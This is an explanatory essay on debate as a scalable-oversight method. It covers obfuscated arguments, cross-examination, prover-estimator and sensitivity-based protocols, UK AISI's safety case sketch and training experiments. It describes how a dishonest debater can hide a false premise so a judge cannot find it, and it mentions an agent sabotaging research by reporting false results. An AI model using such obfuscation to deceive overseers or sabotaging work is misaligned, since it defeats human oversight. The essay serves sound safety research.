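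Cross-examination deals with premises whose meaning shifts during a debate. In one debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice. But water spills only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increases, and it doesn't. Whichever step the opponent attacked, the dishonest debater could switch to the meaning that made it true. Cross-examination saves a copy of each debater at each statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If the dishonest debater's copies answer consistently, one of the steps is false, and if they don't, the opponent can show the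 judge the contradiction.

Other premises are plausible separately but can't all be true. Suppose Bob knows from an error log that a search failed because of an unsorted list. Alice claims that the import script sorts every list, and that nothing reorders a list afterwards. Bob has no idea which claim is false, so he gives each a 50% chance of being true. If he can only report those two numbers, multiplying them gives a 25% chance that both claims are true, although he knows they can't both be. The rules therefore have both debaters condition their answers on the earlier answers of whoever wrote the questions. Bob now says that the first claim is 50% likely, and that the second is certainly false if the first is true.

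Once debaters state probabilities, judging them by whose answer was closer to the outcome rewards exaggeration. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Alice says 99.99% while Bob honestly says 98%, Alice's answer looks better in 98 cases out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead score the probabilities and train debaters to maximise their average score. With a logarithmic score, Alice gets 0.02 points more than Bob each time the claim is true and 5.3 points fewer each time it is false, so exaggerating lowers her average.

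The last rule, recursion payments, discourages stalling. Under an earlier version, a random draw decided which debater picked the next branch, and a dishonest debater could use every turn to return to the same question. Now a debater has to give up a small part of the score to continue. If only one debater is willing to do this, that debater chooses the branch. If both are, one of them is picked at random to choose. The rule doesn't itself expose a false premise, but a debater who keeps steering the debate away from one loses points.

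| Smuggled premise | Rule that can expose it | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| A stated subclaim that is false | Objection, then a round on that subclaim | Bob knows which subclaim is false |
| A premise that Alice leaves out | The added question about the whole round | Bob notices that it is missing |
| A premise that changes its meaning | Cross-examination | A question short enough to separate the meanings |
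| Premises that can't all be true | Conditioned answers | Bob knows that they conflict |
| A premise that both debaters accept | None | – |

### The lookup function in a debate

Suppose Alice claims that the lookup function returns the right record for every request. Her two subclaims are that binary search finds the right position in a sorted list and that the function returns the record that belongs to that position. Bob has found the caller with the unsorted list, but he can't usefully object to either subclaim, because both are true. He chooses the added question instead and points out that her subclaims don't cover unsorted lists.

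Alice can accept the point and retreat to the weaker claim about sorted lists, which loses her the debate but leaves the judge with a true statement. Or she can supply the missing premise by claiming that every caller passes a sorted list. Bob objects and shows the list 2, 9, 5, 14, 20. The judge sees that 5 comes after 9 and rules for Bob without reading the program.

If the new list is 14, 2, 20, 5, 9, Alice can answer that it is sorted as text. Bob then asks an earlier copy of her whether "sorted" in her first subclaim meant text order or number order. If the copy answers number order, the new list isn't sorted. If it answers text order, the search doesn't work on the new list.

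The outcome is different if Bob assumes the lists are sorted. Under the early rules, the judge had to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and treat anything both debaters accepted as true. This can go wrong even if neither debater lies. The debaters would normally be two copies of one model, which makes them equally strong but probably also gives them the same blind spots. If the model has mostly seen programs that sort their lists, it may not occur to either copy to check, and then rules about how to challenge premises don't help.

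### A false step that nobody can find

Bob won because he knew which list was unsorted. Barnes and Christiano describe a much harder situation, the obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that Alice's conclusion is wrong, so at least one step must be false, but neither knows where the error is.

Their formal example starts with a false claim F. Alice picks another claim A that, as far as anyone can tell, has a 50% chance of being true. She then offers two premises, A and A ⇒ F. F follows from them, so the added question gives Bob nothing to attack. A ⇒ F means only that either A is false or F is true. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is true exactly when A is false, so one of the two premises must be false. Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

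If Bob disputes A, Alice picks another 50% claim, B, and defends A with B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. If he disputes A ⇒ F, she picks a claim C and defends A ⇒ F with C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). Each pair again implies the statement it is used to defend. Across both cases, the tree now has four leaves.

If A is true, both leaves that defend A are true, because an implication with a true conclusion is always true. But A ⇒ F is false. If C is true, C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is false because its premise is true and its conclusion is false, and the last leaf is true because its premise is false. If C is false, C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is true, and the last leaf is false because its premise is true and its conclusion is false. If A is false, both leaves that defend A ⇒ F are true, and B determines in the same way which of the two leaves that defend A is false.

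| A | B or C | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | C true | True | True | **False** | True |
| True | C false | True | True | True | **False** |
| False | B true | **False** | True | True | True |
| False | B false | True | **False** | True | True |

Exactly one leaf is false in each case. If the 50% chances are independent, each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one. Alice can split the leaves again in the same way, and every round doubles their number while keeping exactly one false. After d rounds there are 2^d leaves, and if Bob has to guess at each branch, his chance of reaching the false one is 1 in 2^d. That is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and about 1 in a million after twenty.

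Conditioning lets Bob say correctly that if A is true, A ⇒ F is false, and this may impress the judge. But he still can't tell which branch to take, because he would have to know whether A is true, then whether B or C is, and so on at each later step. Alice has chosen these claims because nobody knows whether they are true.

The same trick works in ordinary language. Alice picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to support her answer if people accept it. She then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, Barnes and Christiano write, she is either defending something true or has a large number of false claims that she is "allowed to assume". The rules allow these smuggled premises because Bob can follow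 only one branch, and the false claim stays in a branch he passed over.

### Does RSA-2048 have prime factors?

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Suppose two debaters argue about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself, and neither can find them. The honest debater runs a test that shows the number isn't prime, and supports the test with a two-part proof that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right about such numbers. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X.

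At least one of those two claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which. Anyone who could reliably answer such questions could factor the number, since about a thousand answers, each halving the range, would lead to a factor. The dishonest debater can likewise say that one of the two parts of the honest proof must be wrong, though it's hard to tell which. If both debaters keep splitting up their arguments, any claim the judge checks will be true if it comes from the honest proof and almost certainly true if it comes from the dishonest one.

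A judge who believes every long argument in which nobody can find a mistake will accept dishonest ones, but refusing to believe any such argument would mean rejecting long honest proofs too.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest side could explain that people know how to check proofs about primality tests, whereas finding the factors of a huge number is extremely hard. Not finding a mistake is then good evidence for the honest proof but almost no evidence for the dishonest one. But the honest debater needs an explanation like this that the judge can follow, and there may not be one.

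### Physics debates between people

The problem first showed up in experiments that used questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The debaters understood the physics well and the judges didn't, which was meant to imitate the gap between a very capable AI system and its human overseer. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

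Judges recruited from online task sites were often inattentive, but the early free-form debates were still unreliable with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each one. The researchers eventually screened judges with a short test. To pass, people had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would be careful readers who still needed the debate.

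Barnes ran into an obfuscated argument while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was sure that without friction they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, seemed to show that one would squirt further. As the honest debater, she couldn't find the mistake in the argument she had just made as the dishonest one.

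The team then constructed such arguments on purpose, and as far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied. They found no obvious difference between these arguments and honest ones. The honest argument trees had 20 to 30 nodes when the researchers stopped, with much of each tree still unwritten, and a mistake in any of many nodes could invalidate the conclusion. Judges would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater. Even that may not be enough, because if 30 claims each have an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that all of them are true is 74%.

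The researchers built these examples themselves and didn't measure how often a dishonest debater would win this way. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Still, the researchers saw no easy way to find the flaws without checking every node, and an AI system rewarded for winning might well discover the same strategy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs.

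Barnes commented under the *Debate update* that amplification has the same problem when a decomposition contains subquestions that the model can't solve. Suppose a person checks whether RSA-2048 is prime by asking whether it has a factor in each of a great many small ranges. A model that always answers no will almost always be right, but the person will wrongly conclude from these answers that RSA-2048 is prime. Telling this decomposition apart from a good one can require unpacking the whole tree of subquestions, which amplification is supposed to make unnecessary.

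### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if picking branches at random would expose its flaws. This works if the argument is small, or if it takes many false steps to make the conclusion wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and its conclusion is wrong only if at least 50 are false. When the conclusion is wrong, a judge who checks 100 random steps will miss all the false ones less than 1% of the time. If one false step is enough and only one is false, the same 100 checks will miss it 90% of the time.

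A judge can check an argument without an opponent if a few mistaken human judgements wouldn't change its result. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two equally able AI systems, one of which tells the truth. They give protocols in which a judge questions only one system, and the result must stay the same when a small fraction of the human judgements behind it change. They think this requirement is natural because people make mistakes, and a result that depends on every single judgement isn't worth much. Tasks that don't meet the requirement might meet it if several people answered each question and the majority answer was used.

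But they also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can work for every computation. If the result depends on every judgement being right, a judge with only one system to question has to check them all. The lookup function is an example, because one unsorted list makes the claim about every request false. Random checks could support the claim that at least 95% of callers pass sorted lists. To show that all of them do, someone has to check every caller or find an opponent who will check them.

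### Writing out the whole argument

Obfuscation depends on Alice's freedom to make claims without showing how she would defend them. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) remove that freedom by requiring Alice to write out her complete argument before Bob says anything, in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob then points to one step, and the judge checks only whether it follows from the earlier steps it uses.

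An honest Bob no longer needs unlimited computing power. He goes through the argument from the beginning, predicts what a person would say about each step, and stops at the first bad one. If the argument has T steps, this takes him slightly more than T steps of work, however much computing power Alice used to construct it. The number of human judgements stays the same whether T is a hundred or a million. The method is called doubly efficient because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge.

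A second version deals with questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and her instructions tell her to exclude any study with clear methodological flaws. She excludes one and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes the estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. Many errors too small to notice can add up to a different result, so to work well this version also needs a final result that doesn't change much when individual judgements change slightly. The number of raters needed grows with the square of the result's sensitivity to those changes.

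For the lookup function, Alice would have to go through every caller and show that its list is in order by comparing each pair of neighbouring numbers. When she gets to 2, 9, 5, 14, 20, she has to write that 9 is no greater than 5, and Bob points to that line. She has to write out every branch, so she can't hide the unsorted list in one that nobody opens.

The guarantee is only that the debate reaches the verdict people would reach if they checked the whole argument themselves. If Alice's plan for verifying the function doesn't mention sorting, and a careful reader wouldn't notice the omission, then every step she writes can be correct and Bob will have no error to point to.

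The other drawback is length. In their later work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the requirement to write everything out a significant sacrifice. Someone making a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the original form of debate, the debaters could focus on one function and ignore the rest.

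*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the doubly-efficient protocol, explains how large the difference can be. An AI system may solve a problem in a few steps using shortcuts it has learned, while a version that people can check is far longer. If the system takes 1,000 steps and each needs 1,000 smaller ones to explain, the full argument has a million steps. Letting Alice write only her 1,000 steps and explain just the one that Bob disputes would reduce the total to 2,000, but it would also allow obfuscated arguments again. Alice could include 1,000 answers to questions that neither debater can solve, exactly one of them wrong, and Bob wouldn't know which one to dispute.

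The follow-up proposes letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of question her argument relies on. In the RSA-2048 debate, he could multiply two large primes and ask her whether the product has a factor below a certain number. He knows the answer because he chose the primes. If Alice can't do better than guessing, the judge has a good reason to distrust her claims about RSA-2048, even though nobody has shown which of them is false. This works only when Bob can make up similar questions with known answers, which he can't do for some kinds of problem. Another approach, prover-estimator debate, has Bob estimate how likely each subclaim is instead of picking a branch.

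## The view that doubt about premises should be carried as probabilities

If the rules require Bob to name the false step, he loses whenever he knows only that there is one somewhere. Prover-estimator debate lets him express this by giving each subclaim a probability, and Alice can gain only by showing where his probabilities are wrong. Nobody has to settle a doubtful premise before the argument continues, because Bob's probabilities include the doubt, which lowers the probability of the conclusion.

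*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes the protocol in plain language. It and the formal paper both came out in June 2025, and a corrected version of the paper followed in July 2026.

### One debate, move by move

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob says how likely her answer is to be right. She earns a small reward in proportion to that probability.
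2. Alice says whether Bob's number is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims, under a combination rule that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as "all of them must hold" or "most of them must hold".
3. Bob gives the subclaims probabilities. He may make one depend on another, as under the 2020 rules.
4. The judge works out how likely the claim is on Bob's new numbers and compares the result with his earlier number. If the new figure differs in the direction Alice predicted, Bob pays her in proportion to the gap. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
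5. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and the debate returns to move 2 with that subclaim.
6. In the last round a person judges the remaining claim directly, and the gap between this verdict and Bob's number decides the payment.

The stakes rise by a fixed factor in each round, so the human verdict at the end carries the most weight.

Suppose 100 callers use the lookup function, and Alice claims that all of them pass sorted lists. Both debaters know from an error log that exactly one caller doesn't, but neither knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to pick a caller, with a 1% chance of picking the right one. Now he gives the claim a 0% chance of being true and each caller a 99% chance of passing a sorted list. These probabilities are consistent because he is certain that exactly one of the 100 callers passes an unsorted list.

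Alice might pick caller 17 and say that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the list is sorted and loses 0.99 in the other case, so her average gain is zero. Saying that 99% is too high also gains her nothing on average. Bob gave her answer no credit at the start either, so the whole argument earns her nothing. With probabilities, a flaw counts against an argument even when nobody can find it.

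Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. A reviewer may be unable to point to a bug but can still estimate well how likely each part is to be wrong.

### Soundness and completeness

One of the protocol's two guarantees, soundness, limits the reward Alice can get by giving wrong answers. Whatever strategy she adopts, Bob has a reply that holds her average reward to roughly the minimum an honest Alice could secure, multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If she is right 80% of the time, she gets at most about 80% of that minimum. Bob's estimates don't have to be accurate. It is enough that Alice can't, on average, distinguish the true answers from answers drawn at random from his probabilities, because then she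 can't predict the direction of his errors.

Completeness means that an honest Alice can secure that minimum reward whatever Bob does, provided she can answer every subclaim she introduces and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion, as measured by a number ρ. If each subclaim's probability is off by at most some small amount, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρ times that amount.

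Suppose ρ is 2, the stakes double each round, and Alice splits her claim three times before a person judges. The stakes are then 1/16 for the opening reward, followed by 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Alice's claim is true, but Bob says it is certainly false, which lets him avoid the opening payment of 1/16. To keep his numbers consistent, he has to be wrong by at least 50 percentage points about some subclaim, and Alice picks that one. After the next split he has to be wrong by at least 25 points, and after the third by at least 12.5. The person then exposes this error at full stakes, so Bob loses at least 1/8, twice the payment he avoided. If he starts telling the truth sooner, he still loses at least 1/8 for the jump in his numbers.

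This mechanism fails when an argument is unstable. Suppose all 100 callers do pass sorted lists, and a dishonest Bob gives the same answers as before, 0% for the claim and 99% for each caller. With one split and stakes that double, he saves 1/4 at the start, and Alice can recover only 1/100 at the end. She loses out even though everything she said was true, because the judge cannot distinguish her honest argument from the dishonest one with a hidden bad caller.

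This is why Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Soundness doesn't depend on stability. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the debate fails to support the claim, but it doesn't reward her for a false one. UK AISI says the protocol returns no answer to unstable questions.

The soundness guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so Bob may lose a particular debate that he ought to win. It also assumes that Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob then finds the best reply to it (a Stackelberg game). The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to build him, because each step of the construction uses the true answers. Bob's size also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only for small splits.

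In the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two have to be similar models and that Bob has to be able to see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against. Another reader pointed out that human judges could have a systematic bias, such as rating every negative-sounding claim as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one the judge sees, so she could exploit the bias. Irving agreed that this is a serious problem, because such a bias can make the verdict wrong even if people check every branch.

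### The correction to stability

The June 2025 paper defined stability using conditional probabilities. It considered every set of estimates in which Bob's probability for each subclaim was within a small margin of the truth, whatever he assumed about the earlier subclaims. An argument was stable if the error in its conclusion was smaller than that margin for all such estimates. This meant that ρ was less than 1 and errors shrank as they moved up the argument.

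The main theorem fails with that definition. The July 2026 version defines stability with marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each claim with no other claim taken as given. Each marginal probability must be close to the truth, but Bob can link the subclaims in any way he likes. In the new proof, an honest Alice also uses marginal probabilities and picks the subclaim for which Bob's marginal probability is furthest from the truth.

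A two-premise example, which isn't from the paper, shows how much these definitions can differ. Suppose a customer list survives a crash if at least one of two backups is intact. Both are intact, but Bob gives each a 95% chance of being intact.

| | Bob treats the backups as independent | Bob thinks they stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| First backup intact | 95% | 95% |
| Second backup intact | 95% | 95% |
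| Second intact, given that the first is lost | 95% | 0% |
| Both lost | 0.25% | 5% |

The marginal probabilities are the same in both columns and wrong by five points, but the chance of losing the list is twenty times higher in the second. The conditional definition excludes the second column because the 0% is 100 points from the truth, outside the five-point margin. Someone using that definition would conclude that errors shrink to a twentieth of their size in this argument. The marginal definition includes the second column, where the error doesn't shrink, and ρ is 1.

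Bob can also easily hide the large error in the second column. It concerns what would happen if the first backup were lost, which he considers unlikely, and neither marginal probability reveals it. The example shows that the definitions disagree, but it doesn't reconstruct the step where the original proof went wrong.

### Independent evidence is a premise too

Not every argument is stable, so it matters how often Alice can find one that is. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that stable arguments exist whenever people can draw on enough independent evidence for each basic judgement. Their method replaces each basic judgement with a majority vote over many pieces of evidence, a technique John von Neumann used to design reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

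That result used the original definition. Majority votes do worse under the marginal definition, because Bob can suppose that half of the evidence fails together. If all the pieces are actually sound, ρ is just under 2, so an error can nearly double at each level.

Someone also has to establish that the evidence is independent. Two backups in the same building are not independent if one fire could destroy both, nor are three test reports that all rely on the same faulty import script. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence are independent, and leave the question open. If the judge merely assumes independence, it becomes a smuggled premise. The formal paper acknowledges that asking people about the individual pieces of evidence can't establish whether they are independent, because that depends on how the pieces came about.

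Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of the problem. In her comments on the post, she pointed out that stability as then defined rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She had always seen the difficulty as telling long honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones, and rejecting both kinds doesn't distinguish them. She therefore didn't think the protocol solved her original examples, one of which sets a long proof about a primality test against a hidden factor of RSA-2048.

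Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her physics experiments could have built more stable arguments from several independent lines of evidence, which might have changed the results. Jacob Pfau of UK AISI suggested testing how often such arguments exist with questions like "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters see the book and the judge doesn't. A dishonest debater could offer a correct proof that differs from the book's, so the judge couldn't settle the question by checking the logic alone.

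### Object to the structure or sample a subclaim

The corrected definition matched a quantity that complexity theorists already knew. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Brown-Cohen, used this match to design a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues there. A person judges the last subclaim.

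The quantity is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims for which reversing all of Alice's answers would reverse her conclusion. Each sensitive block gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim can add up to at most 1. The largest possible total weight of all the blocks is ρ, the same ρ as in the corrected definition of stability. Bob can use the same calculation to decide how often to pick each subclaim. If Alice's conclusion is false, he will then pick a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ.

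Li and colleagues explain this with a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Say Alice tells Bob that 400 of 600 papers do. If there is no majority, at most 300 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 100 of her 400. Bob doesn't have to know anything about the individual papers. He can pick one of the 400 at random and have at least a 1/4 chance of catching a lie. Here ρ is 4.

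Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 support the claim. A single mistake among the 50 would overturn the majority, so a random pick may have only a 1/50 chance of finding it, and ρ is 50. If the rules limit ρ to 4, Bob objects and Alice loses, even if all 50 papers do support the claim. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, because people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement and fails if it contains one error.

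A plain conjunction, in which the conclusion needs all q premises, is as sensitive as an argument with q premises can be. Reversing any one answer reverses the conclusion, so each premise is a sensitive block by itself. Giving each of these q blocks weight 1 satisfies the rule that the blocks containing any one premise weigh at most 1 together, and the total is q. The total can't be higher, because every block contains at least one premise. So ρ = q. Alice can hide a single false premise where Bob is least likely to look, and he picks that premise with probability at most 1/q.

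| Argument | Fewest false subclaims if the conclusion is false | Bob's chance of picking one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of two must hold, both claimed true | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority, 400 of 600 claimed true | 100 of 400 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Majority, 50 of 99 claimed true | 1 of 50 | 1/50 | 50 |
| All of q premises must hold | 1 of q | 1/q | q |

The guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate because they hold for every question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't have to tailor his strategy to Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier, though their paper is purely theoretical.

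### What a chain of "given that" steps costs

After d splits, Bob's chance of catching a false answer in one run is at least 1/ρ^d, so catching it reliably takes a number of runs proportional to ρ^d. This can be far less work than a full search. If Alice splits every claim into 99 subclaims at each of three levels, the tree has 970,299 leaves. But if she can claim at every split that two thirds of the subclaims are true, ρ is just under 4, and Bob has about a 99% chance of catching a false answer in 300 runs.

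Chains of "given that" steps don't offer this saving. The conclusion of such a chain holds only if every step is valid and every premise is true, so the chain is a conjunction. Splitting it differently doesn't help. Alice can halve a chain of 1,024 steps repeatedly for ten rounds. Each split has two parts, so ρ is 2 in each round, but over ten rounds these factors multiply to 2^10, or 1,024. On average, Bob still needs as many runs to hit a single false step as there are steps in the chain.

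The same arithmetic applies to Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments. Each split gives two premises that must both hold, so ρ is 2 in each round, and random sampling is no better than Bob's earlier blind guessing. A limit on ρ below 2 would let him reject the argument in the first round, but it would also rule out every honest step that needs two premises. The number of runs a developer can carry out limits how sensitive and how deep an argument may be.

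Li and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, no cleverer protocol can avoid the need for so many human judgements. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d human judgements to be right with 90% probability whether the conclusion is true or false. For the chain of 1,024 steps, that is 820 judgements. This holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help.

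The limit is consistent with the earlier debates in which a judge needed only one check, because Bob had to find the error himself in those debates. If he does that by predicting how a person would judge each step, his predictions count towards the total. The proof assumes that anyone can put questions to human judgement but nobody can see how it works, and it requires all the questions at the bottom to be different. Bob might do better if he understood how the steps were related. For instance, someone who knows that a single script sorts all 100 lists can check the script.

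Another option is to change the program so that its safety depends on fewer premises. If the lookup function first checks that each list is sorted and reports an error when one isn't, a caller that passes an unsorted list can't make it return a wrong record. This weaker claim depends only on the check, although the claim that the function always returns the right record still depends on every caller passing a sorted list.

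### The rule that joins the subclaims

All these calculations start from the combination rule, which both protocols assume is valid. In the version by Li and colleagues, the rule must give the right conclusion whenever the answers to the subclaims are right, and people must be able to verify this easily. The rule may reject a split that fails the test, and the debater who proposed it then loses. In the example with the published papers, someone has to accept the rule "if most papers support the claim, it is true" before Bob samples the first paper.

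If the rule leaves out a premise, no amount of sampling will reveal it. Suppose the debaters agree that the lookup function works if Alice's two original subclaims, about the search and the returned record, are true. Both are true, and the sensitivity is only 2. Bob can sample either subclaim as often as he likes, but the judge will always side with Alice. The fact that the list is unsorted never comes up, because no subclaim mentions it. An estimator has the same problem, since Bob can attach doubt only to the stated subclaims.

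Prover-estimator debate can even penalize Bob for noticing the problem. If he gives the conclusion a low probability because he knows the list is unsorted, and then honestly gives both subclaims a high one, his probabilities are inconsistent. Alice can argue that his first probability was too low and be rewarded for the difference. Whoever approves the combination rule has to catch the problem earlier. Averaging over uncertain premises in a reasoning chain, as You et al. do, requires the same safeguard.

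UK AISI raises a related concern in its safety case sketch, which takes prover-estimator debate as its example. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one imagines an AI company that has an agent do research in a datacentre with no outside connection, where the danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. The case rests on four claims:

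- training has taught the agent to play the debate game well;
- an agent that plays well gives correct answers most of the time;
- continued training during use keeps the error rate low;
- the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The second claim compares debate with an ideal procedure in which people judge every branch of every possible argument and counterargument. That would take far too much work, and debate is supposed to reach the same verdicts with much less. This helps only if those verdicts are true. UK AISI warns that some false claims might have convincing deductive defences. For example, a debater could define one term differently in different subclaims. If people judge only the claims at the ends of the branches, even the ideal procedure might miss the inconsistency.

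The customer list sorted as text is an example of this. A person can reasonably approve both "binary search works on sorted lists" and "this list is sorted" when judging them separately, and high probabilities for both seem to support a false conclusion. UK AISI notes that cross-examination avoids this problem but prover-estimator debate doesn't, and hopes someone will combine the two. It also worries about truths that experts know only from long experience and can't defend step by step, such as which research idea is promising. Overall, it judges that the safety case isn't strong with current techniques.

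### Training a prover and an estimator

Honest play could be the best strategy in this game even if two AI systems could not learn to play it. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report the first complete attempt to train both roles. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about one billion parameters. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge, and their verdicts were decided by majority vote over several checks.

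In each of up to 100 training rounds, the two models held three debates per question. The estimator then learned from the verdicts by minimising its Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. The prover learned only every fifth round, so that it would face an estimator that had already adapted to it. Its reward was higher when it found subclaims the estimator got wrong and when its splits led to correct answers. A penalty kept it from moving too far from the original model.

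Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without a clear upward trend, and its Brier score stayed noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Guan and Hou had the same problems with models of three and eight billion parameters. The run with the larger model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

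A debate by the three-billion-parameter model shows what went wrong. The first subclaim didn't properly represent the main claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% at every level, even though it could see the whole passage. Splitting the claims poorly made the verdicts noisier, which left the estimator with little to learn from. Because the estimator was badly calibrated, the prover got no useful signal about which subclaims to attack.

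Guan and Hou don't think this refutes prover-estimator debate. They argue that the failure is structural and not merely a result of small scale, because ordinary training may be unable to find a best strategy that exists in theory. That is a real gap in the theory, which doesn't cover how long training would take. But their experiment can't distinguish this gap from a simpler explanation, that the models weren't capable enough. The completeness guarantee applies to a prover that can answer all of its subclaims and split its claims in a stable way. These models, the largest of which was small by 2026 standards, often couldn't write subclaims about the right thing.

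The experiment also didn't test the problem the protocol was designed to solve. The debates were short, and Guan and Hou had neither a measure of obfuscation nor a set of arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They propose, among other next steps, collecting coherent splits before any reinforcement learning, training the estimator on those splits until its probabilities are reliable, and only then trying deep arguments in which the experimenters have hidden a mistake.

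## The view that every step's premises should be recorded and traced

Prover-estimator debate can lower the credibility of a conclusion without anyone knowing which steps relied on the doubtful claim. Another approach is to list the claims each step relies on, so that when one turns out to be wrong, someone can find everything that depends on it. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for checking solutions that language models write step by step. They first had to decide what makes a step correct.

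### Two meanings of "correct"

As the algebra example with x = 5 showed, checkers disagree about whether a step is correct when it follows from a false one. *THOR* (2026) gives a similar case, in which a model has to say which university the author of The Hobbit attended. The first step wrongly names Peter Jackson, who directed the films, and the second accurately reports Jackson's education. The second step is correct if "correct" means that the step follows from what came before, but not if it means that the argument has established the step's claim.

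Researchers have used both meanings. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical study of verifiers, defines the task as deciding whether the latest step is a valid inference from the previous ones. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) instead found the first significant error and labelled everything after it incorrect. In *BioPRM* (2026), which covers laboratory protocols, an early error doesn't automatically make the unchanged steps after it wrong. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that the literature had no formal definition of a correct step, and that in the ideal case the choice of definition doesn't affect the score of a whole solution, since a single wrong step is enough to make the solution count as wrong.

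The choice does matter to someone who wants to know which steps to trust. Under the AutoPRM rule, one slip in a side calculation makes every later step count as incorrect, even if none of them uses the result. Judging each step in isolation would mean accepting the step about Peter Jackson. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, chose a finer rule for grading proofs by three leading models of the time. A step is incorrect if it contains a mistake or derives from one, and "X follows from Y" gets no credit if the proof hasn't justified Y. To apply this rule, an annotator has to work out which earlier steps each step derives from. Grading 1,860 steps this way took over 500 hours. Of the 29 automatic checkers Pandit and colleagues then tested on the same steps, GPT-5 did best, with an average accuracy of 86.5% across correct and incorrect steps. Weaker checkers marked nearly every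 step as correct.

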